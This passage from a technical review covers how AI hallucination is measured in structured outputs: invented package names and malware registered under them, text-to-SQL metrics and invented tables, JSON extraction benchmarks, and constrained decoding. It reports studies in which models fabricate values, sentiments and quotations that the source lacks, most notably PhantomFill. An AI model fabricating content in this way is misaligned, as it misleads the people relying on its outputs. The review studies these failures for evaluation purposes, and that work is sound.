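Packages for the programming language Go are harder to check because their names are usually web addresses, often on GitHub. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted a package as hallucinated if its address was unreachable. They chose this test to save time, and acknowledge that Go can sometimes download a package from an address that appears unreachable.

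A reachable address is weak evidence that a Go package exists, because it may lead to an ordinary web page. In one case, a model left a placeholder for the user to replace with the package's name, and the check counted the placeholder as an existing package. Haque and colleagues plan to run Go's own download command, which is a much better test, but it should run in an isolated environment because the package could be malicious.

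Their method also has no "unknown" category, so it can count a real package as invented when a server is briefly down. This could affect comparisons between models if each model's checks ran at different times.

### A registered name can still be dangerous

Twenty-five of the 2,282 distinct names that Churilov classed as invented in April had been registered by November. At least one of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. Some may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve such names to keep attackers from using them.

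The list of names that all five models invent had been public by mistake since 30 April, which made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. By November, one of the 104 published names had been registered (1.0%), compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names (1.1%). The main comparison, between published names and similar unpublished ones, also found no increase. However, the groups were small, so if 1% of names normally get registered in that time, the study could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10.5% or more. The result is good evidence against a rush to register published names, but the study would probably have missed a doubling.

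The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment began. On npm, 13 of these names led to a harmless placeholder that the registry had put in the malware's place. They count as real under the rules because a package existed under each name when the model wrote it. The other ten had disappeared from PyPI, and Churilov treats removed malicious packages as unknown because their creation dates are lost. The invention rate therefore doesn't count these 23 names as invented, though they are some of the most worrying in the data.

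The rate measures only whether a name existed, so a security team needs a separate check for malware. Churilov searched a public database of malicious packages, which can reveal known malware but not malware that someone uploaded an hour ago.

This is also why Spracklen and colleagues consider a simple filter against the registry a poor defence. Once an attacker publishes a package under an invented name, that name is in the registry and passes the filter. A list of trusted packages would be safer, but someone would have to maintain it, and it would reject many legitimate packages that few people use.

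### Restricting a model to registered names

Evaluators normally look up a package name after the model has written it. Liu and colleagues built PackMonitor, which uses constrained decoding to apply a list of 706,618 PyPI names while the model is writing.

PackMonitor checks the model's output as it is generated and intervenes only once a `pip install` command appears in a block of code. It then blocks every token that could not lead to a name on the list of registered names. The model can continue with any name that starts with the letters written so far, and must finish the name if only one matches. It can end the name only when the letters form a complete entry.

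In the tests, the rate of invented names fell to zero for all five models. This was guaranteed, because PackMonitor's list also defined which names were valid. The more informative result is that responses took 7% to 28% longer, which is modest for a check against 700,000 names.

Liu and colleagues state that PackMonitor's guarantee depends on a complete and correct package list. The model cannot recommend new packages if the list is out of date, or a company's private packages if the list omits them. Users can add missing names themselves. If the list contains malware, PackMonitor will let the model recommend it.

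The guarantee also covers only the names after `pip install`, not those in requirements files or anywhere else a program can list its packages. Liu and colleagues did not test PackMonitor with coding agents. Even with a valid name, the program may fail because the package is the wrong version or lacks the function that the code calls.

Without PackMonitor, 155 of the 1,847 packages that DeepSeek-Coder recommended were invented. With it, the model recommended 1,648 packages, all of them registered, but the study does not report how many suited the task. A model that has started to write an invented name may end up with an unrelated package whose name begins with the same letters. That could be worse for the user, because an unrelated package installs without an error, while an invented name usually causes one that someone will notice.

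Liu and colleagues checked that the models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, stayed the same with PackMonitor. But those problems rarely require installing anything, so PackMonitor would rarely have been active.

Djire and colleagues propose a measure that comes closer to answering this question. They wrote each task from the description of a real package, and they accept as answers that package and the registered packages with the most similar descriptions. A model's score is the F1 between its recommendations and this set of answers, so a model that avoids inventions by recommending nothing scores zero.

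Unlike a single reference answer, this set gives credit for some valid alternatives. But it still leaves out suitable packages whose descriptions are worded differently, and these lower the score as much as invented ones do. Djire and colleagues therefore call the measure a proxy and add a practical test. They remove the invented names, ask the model to solve the task with the remaining packages, and count how many of those packages the code uses.

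## Generated SQL: what running the query shows about invented tables and columns

Table and column names are easier to check than package names on PyPI, because a database stores a list of its own tables and columns. Its engine (the program that runs queries) checks every query against that list. The list is always current and includes whatever a customer has added, so the check doesn't rely on a snapshot that could go out of date.

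In text-to-SQL, a model receives a question in ordinary language and a database's schema (its tables, their columns and the type of data in each column). It returns a SQL query that should fetch the answer. Two widely used benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, pair each question with a database and a reference query written by a person. Three standard scores compare the model's query with the reference query.

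Exact set match splits both queries into clauses, such as the columns to return and the conditions on the rows. It gives 1 if both queries contain the same set of clauses in any order, and it runs nothing. Execution accuracy runs both queries on the benchmark's database and compares the results. For a generated query $q$, a reference query $g$ and a database $D$,

$$\text{EX}(q,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q(D)=g(D)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

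Test-suite accuracy repeats the comparison on a set $S$ of databases that have the same tables and columns but different rows:

$$\text{TS}(q,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q(D)=g(D) \text{ for every } D \text{ in } S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A query that does not run returns no result, so it scores 0 on both.

### Four queries about Ana's incidents

Suppose a helpdesk database has two tables. `incident` lists who reported each incident and who is working on it, and `incident_log` lists who has edited it.

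| `incident`: number | reported_by | assigned_to |
|---|---|---|
| INC0042 | Ben | Ana |
| INC0043 | Ana | Ben |

| `incident_log`: number | edited_by |
|---|---|
| INC0042 | Ana |
| INC0043 | Ben |

Someone asks "Which incidents are Ana's?" The annotator took this to mean the incidents she is working on, and wrote this reference query, which returns INC0042:

```sql
SELECT number FROM incident WHERE assigned_to = 'Ana'
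```

Four models write four other queries:

```sql
-- (a) equivalent rewrite
SELECT number FROM incident WHERE assigned_to IN ('Ana')
-- (b) invented table
SELECT number FROM ticket WHERE assigned_to = 'Ana'
-- (c) real but wrong table
SELECT number FROM incident_log WHERE edited_by = 'Ana'
-- (d) another reading of the question
SELECT number FROM incident WHERE reported_by = 'Ana'
```

The test suite here consists of the database above and a copy in which Ana has also edited INC0043.

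| Query | Result on the original database | Exact set match | Execution accuracy | Test-suite accuracy | Reasonable answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | INC0042 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| (b) | Error | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| (c) | INC0042 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| (d) | INC0043 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Exact set match fails all four queries, including the rewrite. Execution accuracy passes query (c) because Ana happens to have edited exactly the incidents she is working on. It also fails query (d), so its average of 50% is right only because the two mistakes cancel out. Query (c) fails on the second database, where it returns both incidents, but no choice of databases can correct the score for query (d). All three scores are zero for both the invented table and the valid second reading.

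### Where the test suites came from

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, introduced test-suite accuracy to catch queries like (c). They made small changes to each reference query, such as altering a number, swapping `>` for `>=` or dropping a condition. Then they filled databases with random rows, adding constants from the reference query and values close to them. They kept a database only if it exposed an altered query that the databases already kept had missed. For Spider's 1,034 development questions, this left 695 databases, which exposed more than 99% of the altered queries.

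Across 21 systems from the Spider leaderboard, an average of 6.5% of queries passed on the original database but failed on the test suite. Exact set match failed an average of 2.6% of queries that the test suite passed. Zhong and colleagues read 100 of those queries, and all were equivalent to the reference query.

These error rates do not cover invented values. Spider's official exact-set-match script ignored constants, so a query for Ben's incidents would have matched a reference query for Ana's. To compare the scores fairly, the researchers put the reference query's constants into each generated query before running it.

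### Keeping the error message

An evaluator who computes execution accuracy has already run the query, so detecting an invented table needs no separate check, whereas the ServiceNow team needed one to find invented table names in workflow triggers. For query (b), SQLite returns `no such table: ticket`. The evaluator has to save this message, because the query gets the same zero as any other incorrect query.

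Models with almost identical execution accuracy can differ in how often their queries fail to run. The three models in *DRL* (2026) failed 471, 472 and 476 of 1,000 questions, but 38 of the first model's failures were queries that did not run, compared with 87 of the second's and 57 of the third's. The log does not isolate invented tables and columns, because it puts syntax and data type errors in one category. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) describes a more useful log, with separate categories for timeouts, undefined objects such as tables, and all other errors.

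A "no such column" error can mean either that the column was invented or that a real column was put in the wrong table. For example, a query that selects `edited_by` from the `incident` table gets this error even though `edited_by` exists in another table. Searching the whole schema for the column name distinguishes the two cases.

Some invented columns cause no error. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that SQLite treats an unknown column name in double quotation marks as ordinary text. If a model writes `WHERE "owner" = 'Ana'` and the table has no `owner` column, SQLite compares the word "owner" with "Ana" and returns no rows because they differ. If the reference query also returns no rows, the results match and the invented column goes undetected.

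Nested queries can also hide invented columns. In one of their cases, the inner query used a column `disp_id` that its own table lacked. SQLite used the outer query's column of that name instead, which made the outer query's condition true for every row. It is safer to check the names against the schema before running the query and use the error log as a second check.

### How often models invent tables and columns

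Shen and colleagues labelled the errors in 4,602 queries that had failed on execution accuracy on Spider and BIRD. The queries came from four text-to-SQL systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, so the rates are out of date, but few other studies separate the types of error so carefully. The table gives their total counts across all ten combinations of system, model and benchmark. One query can contain several errors.

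| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Table or column that does not exist | 67 |
| Function that the engine does not have | 27 |
| Real column in the wrong table | 176 |
| Other errors of syntax or schema | 119 |
| Value that the column cannot contain | 339 |
| All errors | 3,655 |

The errors in the first four rows normally stop a query from running. Only 94 of those 389 errors are invented names, so an evaluator who counted every failed query as a hallucination would have reported about four times as many hallucinations as there were. Functions count as invented even when they exist in other database systems, such as `YEAR(x)`, which works in MySQL but not in SQLite.

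Impossible values were five times as common as invented tables and columns. One query searched for cards whose status was "legal", but the column contains only "Legal", "Banned" and "Restricted". Such a query runs without an error but matches no rows.

Only two of GPT-4o's 640 errors were invented tables or columns. But these systems put the relevant parts of the schema in the prompt, and the rate is very different without them. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 500 questions about an eight-table Oracle sales database. The table compares three of the paper's set-ups.

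| What GPT-4o-mini received | Did not run | Ran, wrong result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 488 | 1 | 11 |
| Plus a handwritten schema | 25 | 165 | 310 |
| Plus an automatically selected schema and a name check | 13 | 174 | 313 |

The researchers read 50 of the 488 failures in the first row. In 41 of them, the model had invented a table or column, such as `ORDERS_SUMMARY` for a table called `ORDERS`. Seven used a real column from the wrong table, and two used another engine's syntax. Allowing for the small sample, about 340 to 440 of the 488 failures involved invented names. The test is artificial, since a model without the schema has to guess the names, but it shows the effect of supplying them.

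The name check in the last row calculates a hallucination index for each query:

$$\text{Hidx}=\frac{\text{distinct column references that do not exist in their table}}{\text{all distinct column references checked}}.$$

It then corrects a wrong name if the fix is obvious, or returns the query to the model with a list of the valid columns. Compared with the handwritten schema, the full system prevented 12 more failed runs but produced only three more correct answers. Mishra and colleagues inspected the 13 queries that still failed and attributed at most six of the failures to problems with names. The other 174 wrong queries ran without an error, so neither the engine nor the index detected a problem. The index also skips names defined inside nested queries, where SQLite's silent mistakes can occur.

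Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, distinguish names missing from the schema from names that are in the schema but missing from the reference query. They broke 500 BIRD queries into 1,384 smaller tasks and used fixed rules to label five models' answers. In the helpdesk example, their rules would put query (b), with its invented table, in the first category and queries (c) and (d) in the second. The rules therefore wouldn't distinguish the wrong table from the valid second reading.

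The paper calls both categories hallucinations, although the second is not evidence of invention. The first was one of the two most common of the six categories, but it also includes real columns whose table is missing from the query and some style problems, such as the wrong kind of quotation mark, so its frequency cannot be used as the rate of invented names. Nobody has checked the labels against human judgement.

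### When the reference query is wrong

In Shen and colleagues' data, the reference query was wrong in 993 cases, about 15 times the number of invented tables and columns. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in more detail. An AI agent ran test queries on each database and flagged suspicious examples, and SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from a subset of BIRD (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%), a newer and harder benchmark.

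Some of BIRD's reference queries make the same mistake as query (c), looking up who edited a post when the question asks who wrote it. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow examples, the reference query removes quotation marks from the results even though the question doesn't ask for this, so a query that leaves them in fails.

Other audits of BIRD report lower rates. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 development examples (27%). In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 161 reference answers wrong (10.5%). This is lower than Jin and colleagues' rate partly because they also count ambiguous questions, which GPT-5.4 labelled separately.

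To see how much the errors matter, Jin and colleagues took 100 random BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that needed it and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% in execution accuracy and from seventh place to a tie for first. Twenty-six of its answers changed from wrong to right. For 12 of these, only the reference query had been corrected, and 11 of CHESS's 12 original queries matched the new one, so the benchmark had marked 11 correct queries wrong. The other 14 are weaker evidence because the researchers had also rewritten the question or its background information, which gave CHESS a clearer task.

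Wrong references can also raise a system's score. Another system's score fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had made the same counting mistake as the annotators in two examples.

A stricter comparison does not solve this problem and can make it worse. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for a small database on which the generated query and the reference query give different results. The best of ten systems on BIRD scored 71.3% on the official database but only 57.8% after this search. Wrong queries that had passed by chance seem to account for only part of the drop. When the researchers inspected 50 of the queries the tool had flagged, only 26% were wrong. In 10% of cases the question was ambiguous, and in most of the others the reference query was at fault.

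To answer one question, a query had to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database marks normal levels with `-` or `+-`, and the reference query was meant to exclude both with `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the second half as false, so the query excludes only `-`. The generated query excluded both values. The two queries returned the same date of birth on BIRD's database, but the generated query then failed the stricter test even though it was correct.

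For 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference query on some other database. The reference was wrong in 31 of these cases and the question was ambiguous in three, which leaves two real errors. Agreement among systems was a good reason to check the evaluator's own data first, as it was with the package names that all five of Churilov's models had supposedly invented.

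### Queries that run but answer a different question

Even with a perfect schema and an error log, an evaluator has to judge whether a query that runs also answers the question. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the full schema of a retail database with 25 tables. The models passed only 45.5% to 50.5% of 99 questions. In typical failures, they used a table of all sales when "sales" meant online sales, or added up daily stock counts and got a total about 1,000 times too high.

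These queries name real tables and columns, and the engine runs them without errors. The paper calls such failures "silent hallucination" but does not count invented names separately. A short document explaining the company's conventions raised the pass rates to about 68%. The researchers work at Cube, which sells software for recording such conventions, but the improvement is plausible because a schema does not define what a business means by "sales".

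Comparing results can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, the identical-result rule rejected answers that gave names instead of identifiers, or 0.83 instead of 83%. The rule passed 54.2% of answers, while GPT-5.4, which saw both queries and their results, accepted 73% of the answers it could judge. Errors by GPT-5.4 may explain some of that difference, but a rule that treats 0.83 and 83% as different answers is too strict.

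A benchmark can store more than one reference query for an ambiguous question. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) uses two such benchmarks, AMBROSIA and AmbiQT. Query (d) would pass if there were a second reference query for the incidents Ana reported, but an annotator would have to think of that reading first.

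## Data extraction into JSON: invented values in valid fields

People who extract data from emails, invoices or meeting notes usually write the schema in advance, so the model has no field names to invent, but it can still invent values. A database engine rejects a query on a table that doesn't exist, but a JSON parser accepts `"phone": "555-0199"` whether or not the email contained a phone number.

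*The Structured Output Benchmark* tests 21 models on this kind of task. Each model receives a source, a question and a schema, and returns a JSON record. The sources are Wikipedia passages, documents converted to text by text-recognition software, and meetings transcribed by people. Because the models receive only text, their ability to process images or sound does not affect their scores.

The main score, value accuracy, compares values in the model's record with those at the same positions in the reference answer. For example, `directors.0.name` is the position of the first director's name, because list items are numbered from 0.

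$$\text{value accuracy}=\frac{\text{reference values that the model matches exactly, at the same position}}{\text{all reference values}}$$

A response that does not parse or fit the schema scores 0. The table shows the best model for each type of source and how often its responses passed that check.

| Source | Records | Best model | Value accuracy | Passed the format check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
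| Wikipedia text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Text from document images | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

The researchers' company, JigsawStack, sells one of the ranked models, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall. The text ranking may also favor Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came fourth. It drafted the schemas and answers for the text records, which human reviewers then accepted or edited, and exact match rewards a model for wording an answer as the reference does.

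### Many wrong values are not inventions

The paper calls the gap between valid JSON and correct values "structured-output hallucination". The gap is real, but the label is too broad because the gap as measured includes correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. For example, if the reference gives a film director's nationality as "American", the answer "United States" fails exact match. It also scores 0 on the benchmark's softer measure, which gives credit for shared words, because the two answers share none.

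An appendix lists seven values that failed exact match, and only two of them clearly add something the source lacks. One model turned "country music artist" into "American country music artist", and another changed a product's target age from "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35". Two other values lost detail, such as "ISITEK" for "ISITEK Project". The remaining three mostly reworded the reference, such as "First of December" for "December 1st". The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the list doesn't show how common each type is. But because exact match also rejects lost detail and rewording, its failure rate isn't a hallucination rate.

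Gemini 2.5 Flash's exact score of 23.7% on meetings does not mean that it invented three quarters of the values, because the questions were about things like decisions and action items, which two careful people would word differently and might list in a different order. On the same meetings, the model scored 46.4% for shared words, almost twice its exact score.

Format failures also lower value accuracy. GLM-4.7 leads GPT-OSS-20B by 13.7 points on text, but 14% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses failed the format check. Among the responses that passed, accuracy was about 85% for GLM-4.7 and about 81% for GPT-OSS-20B.

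### How one added item changes the score

Value accuracy divides by the number of reference values, so it doesn't count anything the model adds. The score also depends on the position of items in a list. Suppose the reference is the list A, B, C and a model adds one invented item, X. If X comes last, the other items keep their places and the score is 3/3. If X comes first, the others each shift by one place and the score is 0/3.

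The benchmark partly corrects for this with a coverage gate, which multiplies the score by a number that depends on how well the positions in the two records overlap. Both four-item outputs fill the three reference positions and one more. Precision is therefore 3/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.857. On text, the gate is 1 if this F1 is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. On documents and meetings, it is

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{F_1}{0.90}\right)^2\right),$$

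which gives 0.907 for both outputs. The table applies these rules to a record that contains only the list.

| Output | Invented items | Value accuracy before the gate | F1 of positions | Final score on text | Final score on documents and meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, X | 1 | 3/3 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.907 |
| X, A, B, C | 1 | 0/3 | 0.857 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, X | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
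| A, B | 0 | 2/3 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.527 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On text, the gate denies A, B, C, X a perfect score by treating all three correct items as wrong. The output A, B, X scores higher, although it contains the same invention and lacks C. The gate also has a sharp cut-off. One extra value at the end of a list reduces the score to 0 in a record with nine reference values, but does not lower the score in a record with ten, where F1 is 20/21, or 0.952.

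Order matters in some lists, such as timelines, but it would be better to ignore it for a list of someone's occupations. Both four-item outputs would then have a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1.

Low precision does not prove that a model invented content. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a study of extraction from forms and receipts, found extra fields in the models' outputs. Some may have had no support in the document, but others may have been real content that the annotators had not labelled. The paper therefore does not treat its scores as hallucination rates.

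### Semantic tree edit distance

A softer comparison would accept "United States" for "American" and ignore the order of a list. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, propose one called semantic tree edit distance, or STED. Like Flow Similarity, it builds on tree edit distance, but it compares text by meaning, using vectors, and pairs up the items at each level in whatever way costs least. The score at each level is

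$$\text{STED}=1-\min\left(1,\frac{d+0.1\,u}{m}\right),$$

where $d$ is the total cost of the paired items, $u$ is the difference in the number of items and $m$ is the larger of the two numbers.

For the reference A, B, C, both four-item outputs match three items without penalty and leave one unmatched. The score no longer depends on where X appears, but the invented item lowers it only slightly, to 1 − 0.1/4 = 0.975. By the same formula, a list with A, B, C and 97 invented items would still score 0.903.

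Harmless differences can lower the score more. The code page for Amazon Science's *STED and Consistency Scoring* gives a score of 0.865 for two records about a man called John, one with `city: "New York"` and the other with `location: "NYC"`.

Wang and colleagues' own tests support this. They altered 75 JSON samples by different amounts and compared each version with the original. Versions with changed meanings scored 0.954 on average, and paraphrases scored 0.981. Renaming just 10% of the fields with equivalent names lowered the score further, to 0.903. Any threshold for separating changed meanings from paraphrases, as the researchers suggest using, would misclassify many outputs, because the averages differ by only 0.027 while the standard deviation of the scores for changed meanings is 0.039.

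STED is better suited to its main purpose, which is measuring how consistently a model answers the same request when asked repeatedly. A model can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, for example if it invents the same phone number ten times.

*Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) lets the schema's author choose whether order counts in each list and how to compare values in each field. For example, an incident number can require an exact match while a description gets partial credit. This makes the comparison with the reference fairer, but it doesn't check the extracted values against the source.

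### Omitted, null and invented values

A model that finds no phone number can leave out the field, return `null` or make up a number. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, distinguish these cases:

| The annotator recorded | The model returned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A number | No phone field | Omission |
| A number | A different number | Wrong value, possibly invented |
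| `null` | `null` | Correct |
| `null` | A number | Hallucination |

Each field's entry in the schema also states how to score that field. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by a small margin, and a language model judges whether two names mean the same thing. Another language model call pairs up list items, and unpaired generated items count as possible hallucinations.

Ferguson and colleagues tested six models on 35 PDFs. Only 51% of the outputs were valid, and 4.6% of fields passed. The field pass rate is so low mainly because a 369-field financial schema accounts for 84% of all fields, and no model produced a valid output for it. In valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed. The results don't separate the remaining fields into omissions and hallucinations, although the scoring method can.

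A value in a field that should be null is not always an invention. *Demystifying Funding* (2026) extracted details such as award sizes from documents about UK funding and found 60 errors. In 47 of them, the model returned a value where the annotator had recorded none. Seventeen of those values belonged in another field, such as a total budget given as the maximum award, and four appeared elsewhere in the document or its metadata. Only 26 were entirely made up, so counting all 47 would have nearly doubled the number of inventions.

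The rule can also miss inventions. When the annotator recorded "15 to 35 years" and the model wrote "25 to 35", the field was not null, so the mistake counts only as a wrong value. Searching the source for each generated value would help with both problems, although a value that appears there may still be in the wrong field.

Benchmarks also disagree about what a model should do when it finds no answer. *VAREX* (2026) asks for `null`. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, an unrelated benchmark with the same name, score a missing field as if it were `null` and give credit when the field should be blank. That is reasonable for a program that treats the two alike, but it can reward a model for doing nothing. On a form with 100 single-value fields, 70 of them blank, an empty JSON object would score 70%. (The researchers' company sells the system that came first.)

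*SO-Bench* (2025) requires models to fill required fields even when they can't extract a value. For text, the usual placeholder is `#`, which an evaluator can easily exclude. For a closed list without a stated default, models should return the first permitted value. If a schema lists the plans "Basic", "Pro" and "Enterprise", the record for a customer who named no plan will therefore list "Basic". Nobody reading the record can tell whether the customer chose that plan, the model guessed it or the instructions required it.

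### When the source has no answer

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested 13 models on questions that the source could not answer. In one test, the model had to describe people's reaction to a social media post, but was given only the post and its number of likes and replies, not the replies themselves. Usman asked for the answer in prose, in JSON that allowed `null` or "insufficient evidence" in every field, and in JSON that required a value in every field. The table gives the share of answers that made a concrete claim about the reaction.

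| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused 40 of 40 times) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

The results in the last column depend on the schema as much as the model. If a required sentiment field permits only concrete answers, a model can avoid a false claim only by breaking the format. Haiku did this every time, and a program would treat that as a failed request. The middle column is a fairer test because the schema allows an honest answer. GPT-5.5 always gave that answer, while Sonnet made a claim 90% of the time.

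Counting every sentiment label as a fabrication is also strict, since thousands of likes are some evidence of a positive reaction. Quotations from replies that the model never saw are more clearly fabricated.

A second test used 20 support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. When every field required a value, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 records and complaints in three, but it never invented a quotation. It wrote "no quote available" in the quotation field, which accepted any text. The sentiment field accepted only values from a fixed list, which had no option for missing information. The output-level rate was 100% because every record contained an invention, while the field-level rate was 38% (23 of 60 fields).

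None of the three Claude models invented anything about the tickets, not even Sonnet, which had often described a reaction it could not see. When Usman supplied the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so general caution alone does not explain their refusals. A model's fabrication rate on one kind of document does not reliably predict its rate on another.

Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment. When the schema required a value, this instruction made no difference for four of them, though Usman ran only ten trials per model.

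### How constrained decoding can force an invention

Constrained decoding can make the problem of required values worse, because the model can no longer refuse. It works in four steps:

1. Before generation, software turns the schema into a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the output.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero, and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.
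4. The decoder chooses one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and returns to step 2. It lets the output end only when the JSON is complete.

If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$p'(t)=\frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s\in A}p(s)}.$$

Suppose a customer emails to ask for a demo but doesn't say how many seats they want, and the schema requires a whole number for `seats`. These made-up probabilities show what the model might write after `"seats":`.

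| Next token | Model's probability | Only numbers allowed | Numbers or `null` allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `null` | 70% | 0% | 87.5% |
| A quotation mark, to begin "unknown" | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| `5` | 6% | 60% | 7.5% |
| `1` | 4% | 40% | 5% |

The model gives an empty value a much higher probability than any number, but when only numbers are allowed, its most likely output is a request for five seats. Allowing `null` fixes this example because `null` was already the most likely value.

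Some models invent values even when the schema lets them abstain. Usman tested five small open models using constrained decoding and schemas that allowed "insufficient evidence" or `null`. All five still described a reaction in every trial. They used "insufficient evidence" only 12 times in about 200 trials, and only in a field about how controversial the post was, after they had already invented the sentiment, themes and quotations.

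### Does constrained decoding improve the values?

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether constrained decoding improves an output's content as well as its format. The table compares results from Chavan, *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Verma (2026, *Inference for Reasoning Models*), and Ray (2026, *The Constraint Tax*). Each arrow runs from the result without constrained decoding to the result with it.

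| Source | Task | Model | Valid format | Correct content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan | 14 mixed tasks | Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% → 100% | 77.1% → 98.6% |
| *The Structured Output Benchmark* | Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| *The Structured Output Benchmark* | Meeting transcripts | GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% |
| Verma | Tool calls | Qwen3 8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% |
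| Verma | Tool calls | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% |
| Ray | Calendar calls | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% → 100% | 91.5% → 48.0% |

The clearest gains from constrained decoding come when a model extracts the right value but writes it in the wrong format. On one of Chavan's tasks, two models read the prices on a receipt correctly but wrote them as text, sometimes with a dollar sign, where the schema required numbers. Constrained decoding raised their accuracy on that task from 0 to 100%.

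Verma's tool calls came from the Berkeley leaderboard. For Qwen3 8B, constrained decoding made another 15.5% of the calls valid but only another 5.5% correct. This suggests that about a third of the repaired calls had the right content all along and the rest were still wrong. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls, and their accuracy did not change.

A function-call schema also does not specify when a model should make no call. Qwen3 8B correctly made no call on 91.5% of requests that none of the supplied functions could fulfil, compared with 46% for Mistral 7B. The two models were almost equally accurate when a call was needed, so a test with only answerable requests would not have shown this difference.

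Ray found a case where constrained decoding made a model's output much less accurate. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar calls. Every call was valid with or without constrained decoding, but with it, 104 were wrong. In 102 of those, the duration was the only mistake. For example, one user asked for a 30-minute meeting, and the model wrote `duration_minutes: 180`, which a calendar would accept even though nothing in the request supports it. Since almost all the errors were in one field, they suggest an odd interaction between this model, schema and decoder more than a general loss of ability, but Ray does not identify the cause.

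Ray's larger test gave three small models 1,000 short problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that were both valid and correct fell from 12% to 11%. Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Most of the outputs that a parser would have rejected became wrong answers that it would accept. However, one of the three models became more accurate.

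Large commercial models can have trouble with big schemas. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their PDF test with the providers' own constrained decoding, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because each provider supports only some schema features. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, although 62% of its outputs had been valid without constrained decoding.

The paper's figures do not really support its further claim that content got worse overall. It gives a total of 14.7% for research papers, but the results for the six models average 24.5%. Recalculating from those results gives about 608 correct fields with constrained decoding and 604 without it on the same document types. Nearly all of the overall loss therefore came from the rejected résumé schema. Individual results still changed a lot. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%,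 while GPT-5.2's on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that some tasks require more reasoning than others. Copying a price from a receipt takes little reasoning, but a model can't work through a problem first if the schema requires an immediate answer. Verma tested this second kind of task with school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by less than six points in either direction. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, so the loss depends heavily on the model.

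Ray also let four small models solve each problem freely before putting the answer into JSON. They got 40.7% right, compared with 36.5% when the schema included a field for reasoning and 26.8% when it allowed only the answer. Each model had only 20 problems of each type, so the exact figures are uncertain, but their order fits the explanation.

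## Testing the metrics themselves on deliberately damaged workflows

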